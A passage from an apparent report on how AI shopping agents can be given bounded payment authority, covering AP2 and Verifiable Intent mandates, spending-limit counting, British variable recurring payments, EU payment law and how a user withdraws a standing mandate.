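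The mandate's duration is less of a technical problem. But AP2 recommends an expiry time no later than the task requires, and three months is a long time for a mandate that she has no standard way to cancel in version 0.2.

**The monthly limit.** AP2's budget condition caps the total the agent can spend under one payment mandate. If Ana sets the cap at 300 euros, the agent will run out of money after four or five orders. If she sets it at 900 for the whole period, the agent could spend 400 euros in the first month by placing five orders at the 80-euro limit between 15 January and 12 February. To limit spending by month, she can sign three payment mandates on the first day, each with its own dates and a 300-euro cap. If "a month" means a calendar month, she needs four.

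The credential provider is well placed to keep the total because it sees the payments to both shops, but deciding how to count them raises other problems.

AP2's line items condition lists products by identifier, often the shop's stock number, with a quantity for each. An entry can name several acceptable products, so Ana could permit either of two coffees, but the agent can't substitute anything she hasn't listed. The basket has to match the list exactly. In the documentation's example, the list has one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A basket with only the shoes fails, and so does one with both the red and the blue pairs. The condition can't express "groceries", "no wine" or "milk if we are running low".

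The list also covers only one checkout. AP2's designers left out support for splitting it across several because they had not settled how to prevent duplicate orders. Ana could sign thirteen lists in January if she already knew what she would want to eat in April, but each open payment mandate has to refer to one particular open checkout mandate. She would therefore need thirteen payment mandates, each with its own total. AP2 has no condition that adds up spending across mandates, so as the protocol stands, she can have product lists or a running total, but not both.

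She would probably leave out the list. The supermarket would then check only that she had named that supermarket, and an order of thirty kilos of flour for 45 euros would pass every check. The 95-euro order would fail because the credential provider should refuse to release a token for it.

AP2 also makes the shop unlikely to see Ana's limit, because the amount range is in the payment mandate and the shop receives the checkout mandate. Under the doctrine of apparent authority and UNCITRAL's optional rule on unexpected orders, Ana is better off if the shop knew or should have known her limit. A shop that uses AP2 can fairly say it never received the limit. Its processor may well have, and a court might have to decide whether the processor's knowledge counts as the shop's. This matters mainly if the credential provider fails to notice that an order exceeds the limit and the order goes through.

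Another rule may block her second order. Under AP2, agents are not supposed to present an open mandate again unless the last attempt was rejected, so that they can't buy twice on one permission. The recurrence condition is meant to allow such reuse, but only the payment mandate has one. The sensible reading is that recurrence also allows the open checkout mandate to be reused, though a strict implementation could still reject the order.

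Developers may define new conditions, such as a monthly budget or a category for groceries, but a program must treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. Ana's improved mandate would work only with shops and credential providers that had adopted the addition. The others would reject her orders or ask her to approve them. This is safe, but she would have to answer prompts again.

### Verifiable Intent

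Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to work with AP2 and with other protocols. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the overview of a draft specification numbered 0.1, describes a chain of signed credentials, which it calls layers:

| Layer | Signer | Main contents | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential provider | The user's identity, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
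| 2 | User's device | The user's limits and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
| 3 | Agent | The finished purchase | About 5 minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that has to sign the next one, so a shop can trace the agent's signature to the limits the user set, and from there to a company that knows who she is. If the user is present and confirms the final purchase herself, the third layer is omitted and the second is valid for about 15 minutes.

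The agent signs the third layer in two parts, one sent to the card network with the payment details and the other sent to the merchant with the checkout. Both contain the same hash of the checkout, as AP2's two closed mandates do. Their short lifetime leaves little time to reuse a stolen copy.

Layer 2 lasts at most 30 days, so Ana could not sign once for three months. She would have to renew her instruction about once a month, and each time she could check whether the agent had been buying too much coffee. If each renewal also set a new total of 300 euros, it would serve as the monthly reset that AP2 lacks.

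Verifiable Intent also requires a signature from the user's device whenever the agent acts alone, much like AP2's user credential model. The sneaker purchase would not produce a complete chain, because the agent provider signed for the buyer. This requirement makes Verifiable Intent harder to introduce, since the user needs a credential before her agent can buy anything, but it protects her better against a provider that misstates her instructions.

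Mastercard does little more than AP2 to define groceries. It distinguishes conditions that a program can enforce, such as the amount and the merchant, from descriptions that only provide context, such as a product's name, brand, colour or size. In one of its examples, the instruction is to buy "a racket and some balls under $300" from a named tennis shop. A program can check the price and the shop. If the agent chooses a badminton racket, the descriptive fields won't stop the purchase, though the record will help in a later dispute.

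When Mastercard launched the format in March 2026, Fourez wrote that it would become part of Agent Pay within months.

### The move to the FIDO Alliance

On 28 April 2026, Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. FIDO Alliance (2026) assigned both to its Payments Technical Working Group, whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. It also set up an Agentic Authentication Technical Working Group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, to work out how people can delegate tasks to agents without sharing their passwords.

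The payments group has to reconcile two overlapping designs, AP2 and Verifiable Intent. AP2 specifies signed credentials and hashes for use as evidence, and Verifiable Intent has its own vocabulary of limits. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, divides them more neatly, describing AP2 as the layer that defines and communicates consent and Verifiable Intent as the layer that proves it. But he also warns that protocols may come to represent consent and constraints in different ways. If "300 euros" means a total for the mandate in one and a monthly allowance in the other, a valid signature won't settle which limit applies.

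The FIDO Alliance treats both contributions as starting points. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* says that the payments group will evaluate and develop them further, and lists specifications for secure delegation, verifiable authorisation and payment execution as work in progress. In September 2026, the alliance's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* that "the work ahead" still included ways for users to authorise agents and withdraw their permission, and for merchants and banks to verify the agents.

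In a parallel effort by the card industry, EMVCo, the technical body that manages the specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the framework aims to show the parties to a card payment what the consumer authorised the agent to do, which is information they do not routinely exchange today. The two efforts may fit together, since the wallet's card credential in AP2's pet rabbit example already has a type named after EMVCo.

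For now, companies that adopt these formats are building on drafts. The sample agents that come with AP2 use mock payment firms. Each type of AP2 mandate has a version number, and the program that checks it must match that number exactly. If a shop stopped accepting version 1 in March, a version 1 mandate that Ana signed in January would stop working there, even though her wishes had not changed.

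### Could signing a mandate count as strong customer authentication?

When Ana approves an open mandate with her fingerprint, and her phone signs it with a key that never leaves the device, she supplies inherence and possession. This looks a lot like strong customer authentication (SCA). According to the FIDO Alliance, Verifiable Intent requires such a biometric step before an agent can complete a purchase. Under AP2, the trusted surface should also authenticate the user, for example with biometrics.

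Neither format is presented as satisfying the law. Mastercard states that its references to PSD2 and SCA are for information only. AP2 defines SCA and dynamic linking in its glossary but does not explain how an open mandate could meet the requirement to link a code to one amount and one payee.

Dynamic linking is the main difficulty. Ana approved the open mandate with her fingerprint, but it names two shops and no final amount. The closed mandate names one shop and the exact price, and changing either makes it invalid, much as PSD2 requires of an authentication code. But the agent signs the closed mandate with its own key while Ana is asleep, so the chain contains the payer's approval and the final payment details under different signatures.

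This gap is narrower for a single purchase. The sneaker mandate names one payee, sets a maximum of 200 dollars and covers one order. That resembles the case the European Commission had in mind when it allowed payers to authenticate a maximum because the final price was still unknown. An issuer could argue that the agent's later choice of a 199-dollar pair makes no difference. That argument would be much harder to make for thirteen orders from two supermarkets.

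Who runs the trusted surface also matters. If Ana approves the mandate in her issuer's own app, the issuer authenticates her itself. If she approves it in the agent provider's app and the provider signs for her, the issuer receives only the provider's assurance that she was there. The issuer would remain responsible under PSD2 for a check it had not seen, so the provider model is the weakest candidate for SCA.

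A signed mandate could more easily work where the rules require SCA only at the start, such as when Ana adds both shops to a list of trusted payees or agrees that they may charge her card. Her issuer would still have to accept the mandate for that purpose. Whether the weekly orders can then go through while she sleeps depends on the exemptions and the rules for merchant-initiated transactions, not on the signature.

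## Setting scope and spending limits

A limit protects Ana only if a firm checks each payment against it before the money moves. Her instruction contains six kinds of limit, which differ in who can check them and what the checker has to know.

| Limit | Ana's version | Who can check it | When | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount per payment | 80 euros an order | Credential provider, card network or issuer | Before releasing a token, and again at issuer approval | The mandate and the amount |
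| Total | 300 euros a month | A firm that sees every payment | Before each payment | The mandate, the amount and a running total |
| Frequency | One order a week | A firm that sees every payment | Before each payment | The mandate and the dates of earlier payments |
| Payee | Two named shops | Credential provider or card network; each shop for its own name | Before releasing a token, and at checkout | The list and a reliable identity for the shop |
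| Goods | Groceries | The shop | At checkout | The basket and a usable definition of groceries |
| Time | 15 January to 15 April | Any firm that receives the mandate | At every step | The mandate and a clock |

The assistant can check its own orders against all six limits, and a well-built one will, because Ana may lose a delivery slot if an order is refused. But she set the limits in case the assistant makes a mistake, so someone else has to check the orders too.

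### One payment or a running total

A firm checks the 80-euro ceiling by comparing it with the order amount, so a credential provider that has never dealt with Ana can read her mandate and refuse an order for 95 euros. Every firm that holds a copy of the mandate will reach the same answer. Firms can check the dates the same way, and also the list of shops once they have matched the shop's name to its registered details.

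The ceiling alone does little to limit total spending, though. An agent can split a 95-euro basket into payments of 50 and 45 euros, and both will pass. An agent stuck in a loop, placing an 80-euro order every hour, would spend 1,920 euros in a day without breaking the ceiling. The weekly frequency limit and the monthly total would stop it, but nobody can check those from the mandate alone, because it doesn't record what the agent has already spent.

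Suppose the agent has placed three orders of 80 euros this month, leaving 60 euros of its 300-euro monthly limit. A fourth order for 75 euros is under the per-order ceiling, so a firm that had only the mandate would let it through. A firm that had also kept track of spending would have to refuse it, because the month's total would reach 315 euros. The agent could then cut the order to 60 euros, wait until next month or ask Ana.

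An agent can also exceed its limit when orders arrive together. Suppose it has spent 160 euros and sends a 75-euro order to each of two shops at the same moment. If the firm adds each order separately to the stored total of 160, each comes to 235 and passes, and the agent has now spent 310. To prevent this, the firm has to set aside the first 75 euros before it checks the second order.

Enforcing a total spending limit also depends on who tracks the payments. Each shop sees only its own sales. Ana's issuer sees every payment on her card and can tell the assistant's orders from her own purchases if the assistant has its own token. But if the assistant may also use a card from another bank, neither issuer sees all of its spending. An AP2 mandate can be restricted to particular cards, so Ana could avoid this problem by naming only one.

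If each shop's payment provider keeps its own count, each will allow 300 euros, so the agent can spend 600 in a month and still be within her limit in both sets of records. The weekly frequency limit fails in the same way, because each provider will allow one order a week. If one firm counted the frequency for both shops and only the totals were separate, the agent could place at most five orders in a month, and the per-order ceiling would hold its spending to 400 euros.

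Over the whole mandate, a quick estimate of four orders a month gives twelve orders and 960 euros, against 900 with the monthly limit. Ana's dates in fact leave room for thirteen orders if the assistant orders exactly every seven days from 15 January. On that schedule, the figures are a little different:

| How the firms count | Most the agent can spend by 15 April |
|---|---|
| Weekly orders, no monthly limit | 1,040 euros |
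| 300 euros per calendar month | 1,000 euros |
| 300 euros per month from the 15th | 900 euros |
| 300 euros in any 30 days | 840 euros |
| 300 euros per month from the 15th, with the total and the frequency counted separately for each shop | 1,800 euros |

As long as one firm enforces the weekly frequency, the monthly limit reduces the worst case by at most 200 euros. Counting separately for each shop doubles the worst case. Ana would therefore gain more from having a single firm do the counting than from choosing a slightly lower limit.

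### How AP2 counts

In AP2, the firm that verifies the payment mandate has to do the counting. That is normally the credential provider, sometimes together with the card network. AP2 sets out a separate test for each condition:

- **Amount range.** The payment must be no higher than the maximum and no lower than the minimum, if there is one. It must also be in the currency that the mandate names.
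- **Budget.** The checker adds the requested amount to the amounts of all earlier closed mandates under the same open mandate. The sum must not exceed the budget. Once the checker approves the payment, it adds the amount to the total.
- **Recurrence.** Enough time must have passed since the agent last presented a payment mandate to fit the stated frequency, such as weekly. The maximum number of occurrences must also be "greater than or equal to the current occurrences".

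The budget test correctly rejects Ana's fourth order, since 240 plus 75 is more than 300. But the designers don't explain how to handle refunds or cancelled orders. If Ana returns a 20-euro bottle of oil, the shop refunds her card, but the rule only adds to her total, so her remaining budget stays 20 euros too low. If the credential provider releases a token and the shop then cancels the order, a program that follows the rule strictly would count money that never left her account. A careful provider could use the payment receipts to correct the total, but two providers might do this differently.

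The recurrence test leaves more room for disagreement because the designers don't define how far apart weekly orders must be. If the assistant orders at noon one Thursday and at 11:50 the next, a program that counts 168 hours will refuse, while one that counts calendar weeks will approve. The interval also starts when the agent last presented a mandate, whether or not the payment succeeded. If a shop's system fails on Thursday and the agent tries again on Friday, a strict program could make Ana wait another week for her groceries.

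The maximum number of occurrences can also be read in two ways. Suppose Ana's mandate allows 13 payments and the agent has made 13. If "current occurrences" means the payments already made, the count is 13, which doesn't exceed the limit, and a fourteenth order passes. If it includes the new order, the count is 14 and the order fails. The first reading could let the agent spend up to 80 euros more, and Ana couldn't tell from the mandate which reading her provider uses.

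When orders arrive at the same time, AP2 relies mostly on its rule that the agent must not reuse an open mandate unless the last attempt failed. Credential providers, networks and processors may reject overlapping purchases but don't have to. Requiring them to do so would be safer, because a fault in the agent's code could otherwise cause overspending.

Some software that checks AP2 mandates does not yet keep a running total of spending. Farigate, for example, sells a gate that verifies an agent's mandates before a payment goes ahead. According to Farigate's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify*, the gate records budget and recurrence conditions as evidence, but enforcing them is still on the company's roadmap. If nothing else tracked Ana's spending, her record would show a 300-euro limit and 315 euros of approved orders. That might help her in a dispute, but it wouldn't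 stop the fourth order.

### Cents and euros

AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, so Ana's ceiling should appear as 8000. The sneaker mandate follows this rule and writes 200 dollars as 20000. But the example directly below the rule has a maximum of 100.50, evidently meaning 100 dollars and 50 cents.

A developer who copies the example would write Ana's ceiling as 80. A credential provider that follows the rule would read this as 80 cents. It would refuse her first order, for 63.40 euros, so she would not get her groceries but would not lose any money.

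The opposite mistake is worse. If the developer follows the rule and writes 8000, but the credential provider built its software from the example, that software will read a ceiling of 8,000 euros. It would approve an order for 95 euros, or for 950. Ana could not catch this when she approved the mandate, because the error is in another company's software and her phone might correctly display 80.00 euros.

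The budget has no stated unit, but its example, 1000.00, suggests dollars rather than cents. A developer might therefore reasonably write Ana's 300-euro monthly limit as 300, while writing her 80-euro ceiling in cents as 8000. A provider that adds up payments in cents would compare her first order, 6340, with 300 and refuse it. If the developer instead writes 30000 and the provider reads it as euros, the limit becomes 30,000 euros. Weekly orders of at most 80 euros could not come close to that in a month, so the limit would have no effect and the mistake would probably go unnoticed.

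Before going live, each pair of companies should test their systems with known amounts. If the limit is 80 euros, an order for 80.00 euros must pass and one for 80.01 must fail. They should repeat the test in a currency such as the yen, which has no minor unit, because software that always divides by 100 would get the amount wrong. Checking only that amounts are whole numbers is a weaker safeguard. It would reject 100.50 but accept both 80 and 8000, so it would not catch a mix-up between euros and cents.

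### When the final amount changes

Unlike the price of a pair of sneakers, the price of a week's groceries often isn't final at checkout. Suppose the supermarket signs a checkout for 78.40 euros. When it packs the order, the apples weigh more than expected and a more expensive coffee replaces Ana's usual one, so the total rises to 81.10 euros.

Under AP2, the supermarket can't charge the higher amount, because changing the checkout changes its hash, which then no longer matches the closed mandates. The agent could sign new ones, but the credential provider would have to refuse them because 81.10 is over the ceiling. The shop could remove an item or cover the difference itself. It might also try to charge the missing 2.70 euros as a separate payment, which would stay under the 80-euro ceiling but break the weekly frequency limit. Delivery fees cause the same problem when the agent chooses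 a slot late. For example, a 4.90-euro fee brings a 76-euro basket to 80.90.

The shop could instead ask for a maximum of 80 euros and charge whatever the order finally costs. For card payments of this kind, PSD2 allows the issuer to block money on the payer's account only if she has consented to the exact amount, and requires it to release the block promptly once it knows the final price. Ana would have to give that consent in advance, so her mandate should state that shops may reserve up to the ceiling.

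The firm that keeps the running total then has to decide whether to count the amounts it reserves or the amounts shops actually charge. Suppose Ana lets her agent spend 300 euros, and the firm reserves 80 euros for each of three orders that end up costing 72 euros each. The agent has 60 euros left if the firm counts reservations and 84 if it counts charges, so a 75-euro order would fail under the first method and pass under the second. Actual charges reflect what Ana meant by a 300-euro limit, but the firm can count them only after the shops report them. Until a shop reports its charge, the firm should count the reservation, because otherwise two orders in quick succession could take her over the limit.

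Foreign currencies cause a different mismatch. AP2's amount range applies only in the currency it names, so a mandate in euros would fail at a shop that charges Swiss francs, however small the purchase. If Ana wanted to buy from an American shop, she would need a mandate in dollars, and her issuer would convert each payment at its own rate. With a rate of 0.90 euros to the dollar and a 3% fee, an 80-dollar order would cost her 74.16 euros. If the dollar rose to one euro, the same order would cost 82.40 euros. A dollar cap therefore doesn't limit how many euros leave her account, and only her issuer could apply a limit that does.

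### Limits held by the bank in Britain

Britain already has a working system, variable recurring payments (VRPs), in which a bank holds a customer's limits and applies them to payments she doesn't approve one by one. VRPs began as a way to move money between a person's own accounts, for example to sweep spare cash into savings. According to Salt Edge (2026), which supplies the technology, a consumer using a commercial VRP authorises a business once and sets the maximum per payment, the frequency and an expiry date.

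The customer sets this up with her own bank, and a regulated firm sends the bank each payment request. The bank checks each request against the permission and refuses any that exceeds a limit. Britain's technical standard for VRPs also allows a cap on the total for a period, such as a week or a month. The permission must state whether the period follows the calendar or starts on the day of consent, which Ana's "300 euros a month" did not specify.

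VRPs make up about 16% of open-banking payments, according to *An industry first* by Open Banking, the body that maintains the British standards. The Paypers' *UK banks and fintechs launch open banking payment scheme* (2026) puts all open-banking payments at more than 37 million a month. If both figures describe the same period, people make roughly six million VRPs a month. Most of these were probably transfers between people's own accounts, where a payment that goes wrong leaves the money with its owner. Banks therefore appear able to apply such limits on a large scale, but the figures don't show how people choose limits when the money goes to a shop.

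On 2 June 2026, the UK Payments Initiative, a company set up by banks and fintech firms, launched a commercial scheme that extended open banking recurring payments to businesses. Regulation Tomorrow's *UK Payments Initiative* (2026) reports that customers control who can collect money, how much, and for how long. Lewis Silkin's *UK Payments Initiative launches new open banking recurring payments scheme* (2026) adds that the scheme has a shared rulebook and commercial model, so a business doesn't have to agree terms with each bank separately.

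The scheme does not yet cover groceries. *Commercial variable recurring payments* (2025), from the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's financial regulator, described a first phase limited to utilities, financial services and payments to government. By launch, the scheme also covered charities. IT Brief UK reports plans to extend it to subscriptions and wider e-commerce. Access to commercial VRPs currently depends on agreements among banks and firms, although a legal right of access has been proposed.

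If Ana lived in Britain and the scheme covered supermarkets, her own bank would enforce her 80-euro ceiling and her dates, and the assistant couldn't change them. But she would authorise each shop separately, so her weekly and monthly limits wouldn't apply across shops. The assistant could order once a week from each of two shops, and permissions for 300 euros a month at each would let it spend 600 in total. She could allow 150 euros at each shop, but then the assistant couldn't place three ordinary orders in a month at whichever shop was cheaper. The bank sees all the payments, so it could offer a cap across several permissions, but the scheme's basic design doesn't include one. The bank would also see only the payee and the amount, so it would allow a 45-euro order for thirty kilos of flour.

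The number of counters may also grow. In *Open banking takes next step forward with launch of UK Payments Initiative*, the FCA says it wants commercial schemes to compete and expects others to follow. Competition may lower prices for shops, but if Ana's two supermarkets joined different schemes, her bank would have to add up payments across both.

### Spending limits in EU law

Article 68 of PSD2 allows a payer and her payment service provider to agree on spending limits for a payment instrument, such as a card, but does not require them to. Ana's issuer can therefore offer a monthly limit, a limit per payment, both or neither, and it can decide how fine-grained the limits are. Many banking apps let customers lower a card's limits, but an issuer that offers only a daily limit for the whole card also complies with the directive.

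The Payment Services Regulation (PSR) would require providers to let customers set a spending limit in their contract, under Article 51 of the compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Only the customer may choose whether the limit applies to each transaction or to a period. Customers can set different limits for different means of payment and for each payment instrument, and the provider may not change these limits on its own initiative.

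Under the text, the provider must also not carry out an order that exceeds the limit or "leads to exceeding" it, and must tell the customer why and how to change the limit. The second condition covers Ana's fourth order, since 75 euros is under her limit but brings the month's total to 315.

Raising a limit remotely would become slower, because the increase would take effect only after four hours. The provider would have to notify the customer both when someone requests the change and when the delay ends. She could shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that choice would itself be subject to the delay in force, so a fraudster on the phone couldn't talk her into removing the delay and raising the limit in one call. Freshfields notes that the PSR also lists changes to spending limits among the actions that require strong customer authentication. A software agent that needed a higher limit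 would therefore have to get the customer to authenticate the change and then wait out the delay.

These provisions would suit Ana's mandate fairly well, with two gaps. First, Article 51 covers only the limits she sets in the contract with her payment service provider. If she states her 80-euro ceiling only in the assistant's chat window, or signs it in an AP2 mandate that her issuer never receives, the issuer has no duty under this article to refuse the 95-euro order. Second, Article 51 does not require limits on payees or goods, so she would still need the mandate for those.

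The other gap is that the limit may apply to the whole card rather than to the assistant alone. Ana wants to limit the assistant to 300 euros a month, without limiting what she buys with the card herself. Article 51 allows a separate limit for each payment instrument, but it is doubtful whether the assistant's payment token would count as one. In its original 2023 proposal, the European Commission took the view that a token is not in itself a payment instrument. On that view, the issuer would only have to offer a limit for the whole card, and a 40-euro train ticket that Ana bought herself would leave the assistant 260 euros for groceries. She could ask her issuer for a separate card for the assistant to avoid this. An issuer could also offer limits per token voluntarily, as it can under PSD2.

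None of this is in force yet. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still had to vote at second reading, as Berryman (2026) noted a few days later in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. According to *Ue*, a Radiocor news agency report on the vote, the regulation's rules will apply 18 to 21 months after publication. If the regulation were published in January 2027, the first rules would apply in July 2028.

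### Tight limits and repeated prompts

A low limit reduces what Ana can lose but makes the assistant fail or interrupt her more often. Her first order cost 63.40 euros, well below the ceiling. Five orders at that price would come to 317 euros, and the month that starts on 15 January has room for five. The fifth, on 12 February, would exceed the monthly limit of 300 euros and fail, although nothing had gone wrong. That limit allows an average of 75 euros an order in a four-order month but only 60 in a five-order one.

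Ana could raise the monthly limit to 350 euros, which would add 50 euros a month to her possible loss and probably prevent the February refusal. She could also lower the per-order ceiling to 60 euros, but then an ordinary 63.40-euro basket would need her approval nearly every week, which she set up the mandate to avoid. It seems best to set a limit slightly above normal spending, so that a refusal usually means something unusual has happened. If refusals are routine, she will probably start approving orders without looking, or raise the limit until the refusals stop.

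There is little evidence on how people handle this choice with agents. The largest consumer services provide little because their users approve every purchase. The British shoppers who told Worldpay that they wanted full control may behave differently when repeated prompts interrupt them. The VRP figures show that customers accept standing limits, but not whether they set them close to what they spend or accept the limit the business suggests. To find out, researchers would need to compare customers' limits with their actual payments and see how often they raised a limit after a refusal. Banks and VRP providers already hold those records.

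How tight a limit can be also depends on what happens after a refusal. AP2 lets the agent ask the user for direct approval when the checker can't evaluate a condition, but if the mandate plainly does not permit the purchase, the error is final for that request. Ana's 95-euro order would probably get a final error, so the agent would have to start again with a basket that she approves herself. This is safe, but an order for 80.90 euros gets the same final refusal as one for 8,000 euros.

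A gentler arrangement would let the assistant place orders of up to 70 euros without asking, require it to ask Ana about orders between 70 and 100 euros, and bar it from going above 100. She would see a prompt only for unusually expensive orders. AP2 has no standard condition for this, so her credential provider would need either an extension or a separate rule. The issuer should enforce the 100-euro limit, so that a fault in the assistant can't change it.

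Notices after each order could replace some of the prompts before it. AP2's designers recommend that agents notify users even when the agents act alone. This can work well for groceries because hours usually pass between order and delivery. A 7 a.m. message listing thirty kilos of flour would reach Ana while the shop could still cancel the order. In a normal week, she could ignore the message without delaying her groceries. The notice should come from the shop's signed checkout, because the assistant may have misread the recipe and could describe the flour as "baking supplies".

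## Withdrawing the mandate

On 5 February Ana decides to do her own shopping. At noon she deletes her instruction in the assistant's app, and the app confirms that no more orders will follow. But the assistant signed an order for 72 euros at 11:58, and the supermarket collects payment when it dispatches the groceries the next day. Other firms may also still hold copies of her mandate.

### Taking back consent to a payment

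Under Article 64 of PSD2, a payer can withdraw her consent at any time until the payment becomes irrevocable. If she consented to a series of payments, she can withdraw her consent to the remaining ones, and any later payment counts as unauthorised. Ana can therefore stop in February without giving a reason, even though her mandate runs until April.

Ana may have told the wrong firm, though. A payer and her payment service provider agree on the form of her consent, and their contract must describe how she can withdraw it. An agent provider is usually not a payment service provider, so if Ana deletes an instruction in its app, her issuer may still treat her consent as valid. EU data protection law requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but PSD2 has no equivalent rule, so a cautious payer would tell her issuer as well.

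In Article 80, the European Parliament and Council set the moment after which a payer can't recall a payment on her own. It depends on how she pays:

| Payment | Last moment to recall it |
|---|---|
| Transfer that she orders from her bank | Before the bank receives the order |
| Transfer for an agreed future date | End of the business day before that date |
| Direct debit | End of the business day before the debit |
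| Transfer through a payment initiation service | Before she consents to the service starting it |
| Card payment, or another payment started by or through the shop | Before she gives the shop her consent |

After that she needs the agreement of the payment service providers involved, and for the last three kinds of payment the shop has to agree too.

The card rule is awkward for a standing mandate. If Ana gave the two shops her consent in January, she could recall none of the thirteen payments, and her right to withdraw from a series would be worthless. It is more sensible to read the rule as making each payment irrevocable when the assistant places that order. Ana could then no longer recall the payment for the 11:58 order, but she could still recall the one due on 12 February.

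### When a person's authority ends

If Ana had sent her neighbour Jonas shopping, she could dismiss him just as easily, but his authority could also end without her choosing it. In England, an ordinary power of attorney ends when the person who gave it dies or loses mental capacity. In the United States, the principal's death ends a legal agent's actual authority only once the agent has notice of it. Under section 672 of the German civil code, by contrast, an instruction to act for someone continues after that person's death or incapacity unless there are signs that the parties wanted otherwise.

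All three systems protect outsiders who didn't know that the authority had been withdrawn. Under section 5 of the UK's Powers of Attorney Act, a person who deals with an attorney without knowing of the revocation can treat the transaction as valid, and an attorney who didn't know of it is not liable for having acted. In American law, apparent authority can outlast actual authority for as long as the outsider reasonably believes the agent still has authority. In German law, a principal who told a shop about the power stays bound until she tells the shop that it has ended, unless the shop knew or should have known. If Ana dismisses Jonas, she should therefore tell the supermarket as well.

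Software can't be a legal agent, but the same reasoning would probably protect a shop that deals with Ana's assistant. A signed mandate that runs until 15 April gives the shop good reason to believe the permission still stands. The bank's position is different because Article 64 does not depend on what the shop knew. A payment made after a proper withdrawal can be unauthorised even if the order still binds Ana.

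If Ana died, Jonas would stop shopping for her when he heard. The assistant would carry on until somebody blocked the card or the mandate expired. Her family might not know about the mandate, but an expiry date would end it even if nobody cancelled it.

### Five places to cancel

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that withdrawal should disable the agent's active credentials, stop pending automated work and, where the law requires it, lead to the deletion of data. The user should also be able to end the agent's access without closing the account it was using. Ana cannot do all of this with a single button, because up to five firms or groups of firms may each hold part of the arrangement.

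| Where Ana cancels | What stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | New orders from this assistant | Orders already placed, charges to cards that the shops have saved, and use of the mandate by anyone who copied the agent's key |
| Wallet or other credential provider | New payment tokens under the mandate | Tokens it has already released, and the assistant's use of any other payment method |
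| Card network or issuer, for the assistant's token | New payments with that token | Payments the issuer has already approved, and charges to the card itself |
| Shop, for its stored agreement | Charges that this shop starts | Orders at the other shop, and orders the assistant pays for with its own token |
| Bank, by blocking the card or cancelling a direct debit | New payments by that route | The order itself, so the shop may deliver and ask for its money |

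Cancelling with the agent provider is the natural first step, but Ana has to trust the provider to have stopped everything. Cancelling the token gives her more certainty, because her issuer or the network can refuse the payment whatever the assistant does. She can also keep using the card herself.

If Ana replaces her card, an unwanted payment arrangement may still continue. Card networks run services that send new card details to shops that had saved the old ones, and an issuer can attach an existing token to the new card. Both exist so that losing a card doesn't interrupt payments such as a phone bill. In an emergency, Ana can report unauthorised use of the card. Article 70 of PSD2 requires the issuer to accept such reports at any hour and to prevent all further use of the payment instrument, which would also stop her own purchases with it.

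### The order of 11:58

Suppose the shop received the 72-euro order at 11:59 and got issuer approval straight away, and Ana withdrew the mandate at noon. Deleting the token then would usually be too late to stop the payment, because the issuer has already approved the money the shop will collect when it dispatches the groceries on 6 February. Her withdrawal is also too late in law, because the shop received her consent before she withdrew it. Her best course is to ask the shop to cancel the order before it starts packing. The EU's 14-day right to withdraw from online purchases would not cover the milk, because it excludes goods that spoil quickly.

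The result may change if the assistant signed at 11:58 but the shop didn't receive the order until 12:03. Ana could argue that the shop had not yet received her consent when she withdrew it. The time written in the closed mandate is weak evidence against her, because it comes from the agent's software, and an attacker who controlled the agent could backdate an order. The time at which the shop or the credential provider received the order is more reliable.

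Some shops ask for the issuer's approval only when they dispatch the order. If Ana has cancelled the token by then, the issuer should decline, leaving the supermarket with a packed order and no payment. If she has cancelled only with the agent provider, the charge will probably go through, but it is arguable whether she authorised it. The shop can say that she consented to this payment when her agent ordered, while Ana can say that the shop started the payment on 6 February as part of a series for which she had withdrawn consent the day before. The shop has the better argument where the agent placed a specific order for a specific price. Even if Ana won, she would still owe 72 euros for the groceries.

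The same problem arises with other long-running agents. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an agent that has already sent work to a remote queue and reserved something with another company. Even after the person in charge gets confirmation of the cancellation, revokes the agent's token and sees that the program has stopped, a remote machine can pick up the queued message and complete the transaction.

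Under the proposed remedy, the system first stops issuing new authority under the old permission. Each service that could still carry out an action then installs a "fence", after which it refuses anything that relies on that permission. In simulated tests, an action that was already scheduled still went ahead when the system only cancelled the task or only stopped issuing new authority. Adding the fence blocked it. The tests involved no real payment firm, so they support the logic of the design but don't show how quickly banks or shops would respond.

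Ana's credential provider or issuer could fence off the January mandate by refusing every payment under it. Either can do this without the assistant's cooperation. If her husband used the same assistant for his own shopping, the fence should leave his mandate valid, but the assistant must not charge any of Ana's queued orders to it.

Zhu and Wang also include a third result, besides "stopped" and "still running", for when a service has not answered. Consumer apps could copy this. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes a design for systems of agents that includes a record of how long a revocation took to spread, which actions finished before it reached them and what exposure remains. Ana's app could tell her that it had placed one order for 72 euros before she cancelled, that her wallet had blocked the mandate and that the second supermarket had not yet confirmed the cancellation,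 so she would know whom to call.

### What the mandate formats provide

The AP2 specification recommends that the shopping agent let users manage active mandates and the tasks they belong to. It says that users who sign in a separate wallet or banking app could manage mandates there too, but leaves this outside the scope of version 0.2. The company whose agent Ana wants to stop may therefore also run her cancel button. This fits poorly with a design that treats every agent as a possible attacker, although the company can run the button in ordinary code that the language model can't interfere with.

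Version 0.2 also contains no instruction for merchants or credential providers to check whether the user has cancelled the mandate. They must verify the signatures and hashes and test each condition, but a credential provider that did only what the rules require would accept Ana's cancelled mandate on 12 February. Until the mandate expires, it could support nine more weekly orders, worth up to 680 euros under her limits if her months run from the 15th.

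The agent provider can prevent this by destroying the assistant's private key, since nobody can complete an open mandate without the key it names, but Ana cannot confirm that every copy is gone. Credential providers and networks may also cancel tokens they have issued, but AP2 mentions this only as an option for handling overlapping purchases.

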